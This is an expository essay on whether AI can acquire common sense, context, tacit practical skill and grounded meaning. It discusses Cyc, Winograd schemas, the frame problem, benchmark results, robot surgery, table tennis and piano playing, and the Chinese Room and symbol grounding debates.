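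Lenat thought that a program could not learn much by reading until it had enough common sense to understand the text. The plan for his program, Cyc, was therefore to type in about a million facts by hand, starting in 1984, to "prime the pump". From the mid-1990s, Cyc would gather more itself through reading and machine learning.

Staff wrote the facts as statements in formal logic, and a program combined them to draw conclusions. Most of the facts held only by default and in certain contexts. The rule that you can see a person's nose but not their heart, for instance, assumes adequate light and fails during heart surgery. When rules led to different conclusions, the program compared the arguments on each side. One prototype searched databases for violations of common sense, such as an employee listed as hired before they were born.

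Cyc had some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company Lucid was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. But Cyc never began to teach itself as Lenat had planned. According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to reach about 30 million assertions, somewhat more than Denning's figure of 25 million. That is about 15,000 assertions per person-year, at nearly $7 each.

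Denning blames Cyc's shortcomings on the limits of propositions, but formal logic may just have been a poor way to store everyday facts. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, so nobody knows how much common sense it had. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the software entrepreneur Wolfram (2023) agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. If typing in facts by hand is the wrong way to supply that knowledge, whether machines can have common sense depends on whether another way works.

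### Learning what nobody writes down

Lenat illustrated the problem with the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Readers see at once that "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together "do not resolve such questions".

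The example is a version of one that Terry Winograd devised in the early 1970s. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of such pairs, now called Winograd schemas. A program that ignores the changed word and always picks the same noun gets only half of the sentences right. By 2019, language models with extra training on such problems were scoring above 90%.

So Lenat was wrong about statistics, at least for these sentences. A model can learn a rule from what people write even if nobody states it, as with the order of adjectives. Few writers state that the police generally want to prevent violence, but many describe the police trying to prevent it.

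The schemas proved easier than common sense as a whole. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus reported contradictory answers from ChatGPT, first that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. ChatGPT also gave a wrong answer when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining language models with a system of explicit facts and logic like Cyc.

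### Fixed weights and changing situations

In their 2022 column, Denning and Arquilla focused more on context than on facts. Their main example was an American drone strike in Afghanistan in August 2021. A program that analysed patterns of movement had marked a car as a likely suicide bomber, and the operator authorised the strike, which killed an innocent family. According to news reports, the operator had felt some doubt. Denning and Arquilla argued that the doubt came from something in the situation that the program could not detect. Sensing the context is not always enough, however, since the operator approved the strike despite the doubt.

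They connected such failures with the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot reasons in logic about 100 facts and can perform 50 actions. Moving a cup changes the cup's position, but the robot also needs to conclude that the cup is still white and the door is still open. If each action changes only a few facts, the robot's programmers need nearly 50 × 100 = 5,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians have since found workable ways to avoid this, such as a general rule that facts persist unless something changes them.

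Philosophers use the name for the harder problem of telling which facts are relevant without checking them all. Denning and Arquilla used it more loosely still, for the mistakes AI systems make in situations unlike those they were built or trained for. They wrote that nobody had found a good solution. A neural network generates its own rules in training, but they argued that these rules are fixed afterwards and that retraining is too slow to help while a situation is changing.

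The weights of a language model normally stay fixed while people use it, but its output also depends on the prompt, which can describe a new situation. If someone tells a model that a red cup on a desk means "do not disturb" in a certain office, the model can apply that custom in its next answer without retraining.

Today's models do this mainly through a mechanism called attention. For each word, the model calculates a score s for every earlier word, and then blends in information from those words in proportion to eˢ. In "the river rose over the bank", suppose that "river" scores 2 for its relevance to "bank", while "rose" and "over" score 0. Leaving out the other words, the share of "river" is

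e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 0.79

and the others get about 0.11 each. In a sentence about a loan, the same weights would produce different scores and a different blend. The procedure for calculating the scores is fixed, but what the model does with a word changes with the words before it.

This weakens the 2022 argument but does not remove the difficulty. A model can use only the context it receives, and people leave out details that they have not noticed or do not think worth mentioning. The model also does not carry information from one conversation to the next unless another system saves it and supplies it again.

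A familiar pattern from training can also override details in the prompt. Collins and Thorne (2026) discuss this as "overshadowing" in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. One of their examples comes from Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that a *dead* cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50%, as if this were the usual Schrödinger's cat story, in which the cat starts out alive.

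### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures such failures with questions that are easy for people and embarrassing for a machine to get wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, kept a question only if at least one of five leading models had failed it in four tries and at least three out of four people had solved it. They then wrote close variants, changing names or layout but not the reasoning. The final exam has 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

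They gave it to 18 models, without tools, and had each model answer every question six times. They scored each model on the chance that it answers a question correctly on a single try, and on the chance that it answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, reasoning and language | All 16 correct, vision |
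|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 88.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 4.1% |

A drop between the first two columns is unavoidable, because small error rates compound. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it failed a few questions nearly every time and almost always got the rest right. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

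People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, which is below the best models' scores. The comparison is rough, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that were hard for models and easy for people, and they did not test people on the variants or measure their consistency. If human slips were random, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The models' inconsistency is a practical problem for anyone who relies on them, but it does not show that people are more consistent.

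About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, especially misjudging positions or directions and miscounting, which had little to do with common sense. The visual questions were the easiest for people but the hardest for the models. More reasoning time did little to help with them. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and procedural questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

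Denning could claim some support from this, since people cannot explain how they see that one key lies behind another. But the weakness is shrinking. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16 points higher on vision than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Both models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions.

Overshadowing still occurs. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that mattered. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, although many of the questions, such as the one about the mugs, had no famous version to confuse them with.

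The exam is much less informative about social life. Only four of the 136 families test common sense and simple physics, and only three test implied meaning, including obvious sarcasm. None of the categories covers the customs of a particular society. The researchers also wanted answers they could grade objectively, which excludes many questions of tact, such as whether a joke would comfort or hurt a grieving colleague. High scores on the exam are good evidence of everyday reasoning but hardly any evidence of what Denning calls culture.

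### How physicists dismissed a paper

Collins and Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, use an example from physics to make the case for culture. Physicists detect gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space, with instruments that send laser beams down long vacuum tubes. Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among these physicists, sent some of them a physics professor's paper arguing that such instruments could not detect the waves. One of them called the paper "professionally done", but they all decided not to follow it up.

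Collins put together eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. The first was his own, that scientific training directs people's attention to some work and away from other work. The physicists supplied the rest. They pointed to the paper's style. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and hadn't come across anything similar by the same person. The author had achieved little in science. The paper and the journal drew on the same small circle of authors and citations. The paper also looked like a typical attack on relativity, a cause that physicists had stopped taking seriously.

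Collins and Thorne argue that people learn to make these judgements mostly by talking to other experts in small groups whose members trust one another. Language models learn from writing and, they point out, take no part in those conversations. A model might reach similar verdicts because journals rarely cite fringe work. But physicists would not want to rely on that, because a measure of what is already popular would also reject every radical new idea. One physicist mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Physicists had earlier considered Joe Weber's claim that another type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, because he had earned their respect.

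The knowledge in this example is less tacit than Collins and Thorne suggest. The physicists stated seven of the reasons, and a program could look up several of them, including the author's publications and who cites the journal. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much. But given enough expert verdicts, a machine might learn roughly how much is too much, as the perceptron learned from the inspector. A bigger obstacle is that physicists seldom record such verdicts. They ignore the paper, and nothing in print shows why. Collins and Thorne did not give the paper to a language model, so it is unknown whether one would have dismissed it.

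They accept that a future model might listen to experts talking, but they think it would need structured exposure, like the kind people get by growing up in a society and then training in a profession. A mass of unsorted speech would mix expert opinion with everything else. Collins says that even he lacks something the physicists have, because he never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. This suggests that access and training are the deciding factors, since Collins has a human body and upbringing and still falls short.

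Lowney had already criticised Collins for treating social knowledge as the last thing machines cannot acquire. Collins's example was riding a bicycle through traffic, and Lowney points out that self-driving cars can now navigate it. Lowney still thinks Collins was right to single out such skills as important.

### The goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tried an experiment with the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch, because the first door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and the remaining door has a 2/3 chance. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions answered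 correctly.

Collins and Thorne suspected that the models had improved only because people had discussed Fraser's example online or developers had corrected the answer by hand. In April 2025 they tested this with a new version in which survivors play the game after an apocalypse. The answer from all 20 language models was to switch. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which would make staying the better choice.

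The contrast is striking, but the human group was small and selected. Collins and Thorne received 14 replies and discarded four, including one that gave the same answer as the models, "yes", but no explanation. They had also explained the original puzzle to the people first, which may have made the mention of an apocalypse stand out.

Their explanation is hard to test with published puzzles. They predicted that models would solve the apocalypse version within a year or two because people would have written about it by then. A model's success would therefore count as support for their explanation even if the model had become better at reasoning. They were also puzzled that ChatGPT perfectly handled a version in which Collins made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way in.

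Unpublished questions make a fairer test. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 questions private, and the best models answered 96–98% of the full set correctly on a single try. This is hard to reconcile with Collins and Thorne's conclusion that language models fail "as soon as new kinds of questions are asked". They could answer that these are new questions of familiar kinds, but then they would need to explain how to recognise a new kind of question before a model fails it.

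### Does context go back for ever?

Denning's most general argument about context, in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, is that every conversation rests on earlier ones, which rest on still earlier ones, and so on. If he is right, nobody can give a machine the whole context of anything.

The chain cannot literally be endless, because people have been talking for a finite time. Lenat and Marcus make a similar point about the rule that every person has a mother older than they are. If the rule had no exceptions, there would already have been infinitely many people, so it must fail somewhere in the past, although no generation is the obvious place.

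Even a pattern with unlimited detail can have a short description. A program of a few lines can specify the Koch curve, a well-known fractal, by replacing the middle third of a straight line with two sides of a triangle and then doing the same to every resulting line. Each step multiplies the length by 4/3, so a one-metre line would be nearly 1,800 kilometres long after 50 steps. Human history has no such simple rule, but the example shows that something can be "endless and fractal" and still be possible to encode.

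People manage without tracing the chain. Someone aged 20 has been awake for fewer than 120,000 hours and has heard a tiny fraction of the conversations that shaped their language, yet has learned to respond appropriately from that limited experience. People can usually give a reason or two for what they take for granted, but they soon run out if someone keeps asking why.

The regress is therefore a much weaker objection to a machine that learns from examples than to one like Cyc, because the learning machine can, like a person, respond to a situation without first listing everything the response depends on. It may still have had too little of the right experience, or have started out worse equipped than a child. The physicists' conversations are better evidence for Denning than the regress is, because they contain particular knowledge that today's models have had little chance to learn.

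## Can practical skill pass from people to machines?

Denning's violinist can play beautiful music but cannot tell a pupil how to produce it. Pupils still learn by watching a teacher, copying what they see and practising for years while the teacher corrects them. A skill can therefore pass from one person to another without a description, and it might pass to a machine the same way if the machine can learn from demonstrations and practice.

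In *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning says people's performance skills "cannot be communicated to machines". This could mean that machines cannot perform as skilled people do, or only that they cannot learn those skills from people. A robot that learned the violin entirely by trial and error would show that machines can have the skill, but not that people can pass it to them. Whether the robot could feel what a musician feels is a separate question.

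### Why experts do not follow rules

The Dreyfus brothers' five stages describe how learners gradually stop depending on rules, and one of their examples was driving. A novice changes gear at the speed the instructor has named. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, a cue that is hard to define. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as leaving the motorway safely, and decides which cues matter for it. A proficient driver feels on a wet bend that the car is going too fast, then thinks about whether to brake. An expert eases off the accelerator without having to think about it.

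A rule for beginners has to name something they can recognise without experience, such as a number on the speedometer. The Dreyfuses thought that experts respond to a whole situation because it resembles ones they have met before, which are far too many to list. In one experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan held his own against a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move, even while adding up numbers that arrived at about one a second.

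This is good evidence that Kaplan was not consciously working through rules, but the processes in his brain may still have followed a pattern that a program could copy. Turing made this point by distinguishing rules of conduct from laws of behaviour.

In their 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, Denning and Rousse repeat the Dreyfuses' two reasons why machines cannot become experts: experts do not rely on rules, and machines have no biological bodies. The first reason counts against expert systems, but not against a trained network, which has no list of rules to consult. They also say that people acquire know-how only through practice, often with coaches who already have the skill. If so, the obvious test of whether a machine can acquire it is to give the machine a coach and let it practise.

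### How a machine learns from demonstrations

Imitation learning has three steps:

1. **Record.** A person performs the task many times, often by steering the robot. At each moment the equipment stores the state s, such as the camera images and joint positions, and the person's action a.
2. **Fit.** Engineers train a neural network, called the policy π, to output something close to the recorded action for each recorded state. A simple version minimises the average of ‖π(s) − a‖², the squared distance between the two actions.
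3. **Run.** The robot feeds the current state into the policy, carries out the action, observes the new state and repeats.

The demonstrator never has to explain a movement. The third step is harder because the robot's own actions now determine the situations it faces next. A small error may put the gripper somewhere the demonstrator never had it. The policy has no examples for that position, so its next error is likely to be larger.

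Suppose a robot's policy has a probability ε of going wrong at each of T moments and never recovers once it is off course. The average number of wrong moves is then about εT²/2, because every move after the first mistake is also wrong. If the robot always recovers at once, the average is εT. With ε at one in 10,000 and T at 1,000, the average is nearly 50 wrong moves without recovery and 0.1 with it.

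Engineers reduce the problem much as a music teacher would. They can record someone recovering from mistakes, so the policy has examples to follow when it goes wrong. They can also let the robot practise by reinforcement learning, in which it tries variations and training makes those that earn a higher numerical reward more likely. This can work without a demonstrator, but it needs a way to score each attempt. Whether a pianist hit the right key is much easier to score than whether the phrase was beautiful.

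### A surgical robot

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used imitation learning to train a robot to do part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the two tubes that connect the organ to the rest of the body. People provided the demonstrations by operating a da Vinci robot, a common surgical machine, on pig gallbladders outside the body. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) lists about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some, the person deliberately misaligned the grippers or missed a grasp, then showed how to recover.

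The system has two networks. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one network processes recent images every three seconds and chooses the next task. It also determines whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, issues an instruction such as "move right arm to the right". The other network turns the instruction into about two seconds of motion.

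The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not been trained on, without anyone taking over the controls. A policy that got each task right 99% of the time but could not recover from errors would have about a one-in-four chance of completing all 136 tasks. The robot made mistakes, such as aiming a clip at both tubes, but corrected them. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon and moved less overall, but took nearly 41% longer.

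Eight gallbladders is a small sample. A robot that succeeded 69% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. People also loaded the clips and changed the tools, and tissue outside the body does not bleed or move with breathing. The robot did still perform well when the team imitated blood with red dye, which it had not seen in training.

Surgical robots in hospitals are far behind those in laboratories. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy. Long tasks remain hard even in research. Another review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, describes a test platform where single policies failed at long procedures, but dividing the work among several policies raised success to more than 50%.

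Even so, the gallbladder experiment is strong evidence against the claim that skill cannot pass from people to machines. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations of the same procedure, with about 20 hours of video and recorded arm movements. The files may not hold the demonstrators' know-how in the form they have it, but recordings like these were enough for a robot to do the task.

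### Table tennis without a teacher

Sony's robot Ace learned table tennis mostly by trial and error. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against "elite" players, which heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* defines as players with more than ten years' experience who train about 20 hours a week. Ace could not yet beat professionals.

After more training and some new hardware, it played eight professionals between February and April 2026. The table uses the results in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). The rankings are each player's best, and women and men are ranked separately.

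| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi, 26 February | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| Shiomi, 18 March | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

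Ace beat all four women but had mixed results against the men. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic team silver medallist, thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not match their heaviest spin. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different total of eight wins against nine professionals.

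Ace practised rallies in simulation and was rewarded for good play. Human play still informed its training and design. Sony AI trained it on shots from its matches, so its simulated practice came to resemble professional play. Mukai and colleagues based the reach the robot needed on measurements of two advanced players' strokes, and the speed it needed on the timing of professionals' rallies and the racket speed of elite players' smashes. But Ace did not have to copy anyone's swing, so it is better evidence that machines can have a physical skill than that people can pass one to them.

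Ace's lack of feelings did not seem to hold it back. Hirano normally tries to work out whether an opponent is discouraged or under pressure, and found Ace difficult partly because it gave no such clues. Some skill may also pass from machines to people. According to Nature Asia, the former Olympian Kinjiro Nakamura saw Ace play a shot that had seemed impossible and concluded that people could learn it too.

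However, Ace is a poor model of a general athlete. It is an arm with a racket, mounted on a moving stage that covers half the table. Engineers designed every part of it for this one game. A more general humanoid robot, described in *HITTER* (2025), kept up rallies of up to 106 shots with people. The developers still only hope that such robots will play at championship level.

### The cello and the piano

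The nearest case to Denning's violinist is a robot cellist, and it learned nothing by itself. Sudhoff, Velmurugan and colleagues (2026), in *From Score to Sound*, had a student musician guide a robot arm by hand to the two ends of the bow stroke on each of the four strings. A program then moved the bow in straight lines between those positions. For a note lasting d seconds, up to three, it used a fraction of the bow equal to

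(1 − cos(πd/3)) / 2

which is a quarter of the bow for a one-second note and half for a note of a second and a half.

The researchers played 132 people pairs of short clips, one by a robot and one by a human cellist with ten years' experience, and asked which was the robot. Listeners were right 72.68% of the time, but non-musicians were right only 55.88% of the time, not much better than guessing.

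The comparison favored the robot. Both performers played beginners' pieces on open strings, without using the left hand to change notes, and the researchers removed the noise the robot made when it changed strings. Even so, listeners rated its recordings 2.6 out of 5 for quality on average, compared with 3.7 for the human's. Listeners rated a clip nearly half a point higher when the researchers told them that a person was playing, but this bias affected both averages equally, so it does not explain the gap. The robot also had no sensor for bow pressure, which matters a great deal on a string instrument. The experiment shows that a few simple rules can produce a passable imitation of elementary bowing, which is far from a virtuoso's.

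Pianos suit robots better because a digital keyboard records exactly which keys went down and when. But it is still hard to get the skill from a person. Xie, Qi and Sadigh (2026) point out in *HandelBot* that nobody can steer robotic fingers by remote control fast enough to demonstrate piano playing. Recordings of pianists are also hard to use, because a robot's hands differ from theirs. A movement that works for one body may not work for another, which is a practical form of Denning's point about bodies.

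Xie and colleagues therefore let a two-handed robot practise in simulation. When it then played a real keyboard, it often hit the wrong keys. The researchers compared the keys it hit with the correct ones and shifted its fingers sideways to line them up better. A second network then learned small corrections through reinforcement learning. Across five well-known songs, thirty minutes of practice on the real keyboard raised the robot's accuracy to 1.8 times that of the simulation-trained policy alone. But the reward was for pressing the right keys, so the robot learned nothing about expression from it.

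Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Robotic Pianist*, tried to teach a one-handed robot some expression too. They rewarded it for matching the loudness of each note in a reference performance. They also used YouTube videos of pianists, who didn't have to explain how they held their hands. Software located 21 points on each hand, and the researchers turned these into arrows along the fingers and between the fingertips, scaled them for hand size, and rewarded the robot for matching them. Without this guidance, the robot curled its fingers awkwardly and missed notes when it had to pass its thumb under its fingers.

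They then asked 125 people to rank four recordings of a passage from Beethoven's *Für Elise*: two by people, one by the expressive robot and one by a robot without the extra training. The 24 trained pianists clearly preferred the people, so experts evidently still hear something missing in the robot's playing. Neither the 37 untrained listeners nor the 64 with some piano education showed a statistically significant preference between the people and the expressive robot. That does not prove that the performances sounded equally good to them, and on average all three groups ranked the people higher.

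Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. The physical robot's average scores for playing the right notes at the right time ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 out of 1, depending on the piece. Human pianists scored lower because they do not keep a perfectly steady tempo, and expressive timing counts as error. Training a robot on that score alone would teach it to play less like a human pianist.

The robot's skill was also narrow. Liang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each piece and used only four levels of loudness. The policy got its information from a simulated piano instead of the real one, so the robot could not listen to itself and adjust. A human pupil who could play *Für Elise* this well could start another piece without relearning the piano.

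### What transcripts can teach

Much practical skill involves dealing with people more than working with the hands. A good customer-support agent knows when to apologise and which question to ask first, but may never have put this knowledge into words.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant. The assistant was a language model further trained on past support chats, with information about which had gone well. It suggested replies that agents could use, change or ignore. The agents received it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not yet.

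The assistant increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the best and most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months on the job as agents without it did after more than six months. The new agents kept some of the benefit when the assistant was out of service, so they had apparently learned from it.

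One would expect this pattern if the model had learned good agents' habits from the transcripts and passed them on. The evidence is not conclusive, because the assistant also pointed agents to technical documents, and some of the gain may have come from finding written information faster. The study also does not show that the model could do the job alone, because a person decided what to send. Typed chats are an unusually favourable case, since the transcript already records nearly everything an agent does for the customer.

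Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* argues the opposite, that people have to put tacit knowledge into words before AI can use it. The evidence comes from 102 randomised trials of programmes to help people find work. Differences in the programmes' design and circumstances explained only about 30% of the variation in their results, and Brookings suggests that the unrecorded skill of the people who ran them may explain some of the rest. Measurement error or other missing information could also explain it. Even if skill is part of the explanation, the fact that nobody had recorded it doesn't show that someone would have to describe it before AI could use it, and the support agents had not described theirs.

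### Master and pupil

Smith, Landgrebe's co-author, makes a more philosophical case in *LLMs and practical knowledge* (2024). Smith follows Polanyi in holding that performers cannot fully know the rules of the higher human activities, so a pupil has to learn these activities by doing them, in personal contact with a master. Trainee radiologists, for example, learn to see structures in an X-ray while listening to an expert talk about it. The expert's commentary guides what they see, but they come to understand it only as they learn to see the structures it describes.

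Smith concludes that AI built on "a purely rational and discursive conception of human knowledge" cannot come close to such achievements. This may be true, but it does not apply to the surgical robot, which learned from demonstrations of what to do and how to recover from mistakes. The robot also learned to connect short spoken-style instructions with what its cameras showed, so language had a role similar to its role for the radiologists.

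Smith's argument is stronger for unfamiliar situations. The essay quotes a 2024 list by the AI critic Gary Marcus of things that ordinary people can do but that he expected AI to be unable to do by the end of 2025. It includes riding a mountain bike along forest trails, looking after children in an unfamiliar home and caring for a frail old person. None of the surgical, sporting or musical robots had to do anything so open-ended. Recordings of about 30 gallbladders prepared a robot for eight more because gallbladders are fairly similar and because people could safely stage the mistakes it needed to learn from. Homes and children vary much more, and nobody can stage a real emergency with a child thousands of times to show a robot how to respond.

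## Does understanding require a body and feelings?

Denning argues that even a robot that played the violin as well as a virtuoso could not grasp how the musician feels, because it would lack a biological body. He makes a similar claim about language in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*: "Words are but symbolic representations of meanings, not the meanings themselves." He concludes that language models, which handle only words, cannot know what they are saying. But people's words are symbols too, so the dispute is about what connects a speaker's words to the things they stand for, and whether a machine could have that connection.

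### Care, moods and commitments

In their 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, Denning and Rousse say that machines lack several things, including care, moods and emotions. A person who cares about something, in their sense, treats it as mattering, so it draws their attention and they keep acting on it. Moods are "embodied dispositions" that affect which possibilities a person can see, and emotions are bodily reactions to events. Denning and Rousse say machines have neither because machines have no bodies and no concerns.

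Denning and Rousse give three reasons why a language model cannot take part in making and keeping promises. It lacks the common sense to work out what people are concerned about, it has no body to carry out the promise later, and a broken promise does not upset it. Only the third reason is about feeling; the first two are gaps in ability, which engineers can work on. They write that models "cannot yet" take part, which is milder than their flat statement that machines cannot care.

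Companies also make binding promises, though a company has no body and feels nothing when it breaks one. Rousse (2025), in *Care at the Edge of Automation*, gives the example of a ride-sharing app that connects a passenger's request with a driver's promise to arrive. If a driverless car comes instead, the passenger still relies on the promise and the company is still accountable for it. Denning could reply that people are accountable for the company's promises, but people could be accountable for a machine's promises in the same way.

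### Symbols defined by other symbols

AI researchers call the question of how words get their meaning the symbol grounding problem. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, explained it with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word and finds only more words they don't understand. A code-breaker might eventually make sense of the dictionary by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought that someone with neither could not learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary. A program that only manipulates symbols is in much the same position.

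Harnad's proposed solution has three stages:

1. Senses produce an internal copy of the shape that an object projects onto them. Comparing such copies is enough to tell one horse from another.
2. The system learns which features reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse them with. The word "horse" then names whatever has those features.
3. Grounded words combine into descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

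Harnad suggested neural networks for the second stage, and face recognition programs now do something similar with pixels. The grounding problem is a serious objection to Cyc, whose facts were symbols connected only to other symbols. But Harnad's solution requires senses, which a camera might provide, so the problem gives Denning no reason to insist on a biological body.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's more ambitious argument, first published in 1980, was meant to show that no digital computer could understand language just by running a program, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions to send back answers that a Chinese speaker might have written, but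 he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six main replies. The best known, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. The philosopher David Cole replied by imagining an English speaker whose neurons are each conscious. The neurons might doubt that together they understand English, since none of them does, but they would be wrong. Similarly, Searle's failure to understand Chinese while following the instructions may be poor evidence that the system doesn't understand it.

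The robot reply is closer to Denning's concerns. In this version, the program runs in a robot whose cameras and arms connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle answered that the cameras' signals would reach the person in the room as more symbols. His answer is also a problem for Harnad's solution. Harnad held that neural networks are not strictly symbol systems, but today's networks run on ordinary computers, and Searle could in principle do their arithmetic by hand.

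Even if Searle is right, his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, because he assumes that the room answers every question correctly. Denning could use this argument to deny that a language model understands its words, but he would need a different one to show that the model must fail at some task.

### Can meaning come from relations among words?

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted failure in their octopus test, a thought experiment about two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to reply in place of one of them. When the other meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across bears or sticks. Language models have an advantage over the octopus because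 they have learned from a great deal of writing about both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers are still "deeply divided" over whether such models understand anything.

There is some evidence that text preserves part of the structure of what it describes. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes two findings. Abdou and colleagues found that a model's embeddings arrange colour words in a way that resembles how people perceive the colours. Patel and Pavlick found that models trained only on text could use words like "left" and "right" to reason about navigation. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large amounts of text "somehow mirror the world", and that language models already understand language in an elementary sense.

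Harnad disagrees. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits he was surprised by how well ChatGPT does, and suggests that regularities in language make up for some of what ChatGPT lacks. But he denies that it understands, because nothing directly connects its words with what they refer to. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, he says that language models "cheat" by using the words of countless people whose own words are grounded.

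In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) considers this kind of borrowing legitimate. A model's use of the name "Obama" goes back, through other people's writing, to Obama himself. Most people who can think about Obama have never met him and rely on a similar chain.

Chalmers mainly argues against the claim that language models cannot think because thinking requires senses, which they lack. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything, but judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is some reason to think otherwise. One reason would be that every concept comes partly from the senses or the body, but evidence from psychology suggests that only some do. The concept "two" probably does not depend on any sense, even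 if "red" depends on sight.

On this view, Denning is right about a good deal. A pure thinker could not fully grasp what "red", "painful" or "dancing" means, or know how to ride a bicycle, and adding language would not completely make up for that. Chalmers also does not claim that today's models think, but he cites evidence that a model trained only on text needs only a little more training before its representations can help control a robot. If so, text may already contain much of the background that Denning and Dreyfus thought only a body could supply.

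### How people and models rate words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of a word's meaning models can learn without a body. It used two existing sets of ratings covering about 4,400 English words. In one, 829 people rated general features, such as how pleasant or how easy to imagine something is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. The questions about "flower" included how much people experience it by smelling and how much they experience it with their torso.

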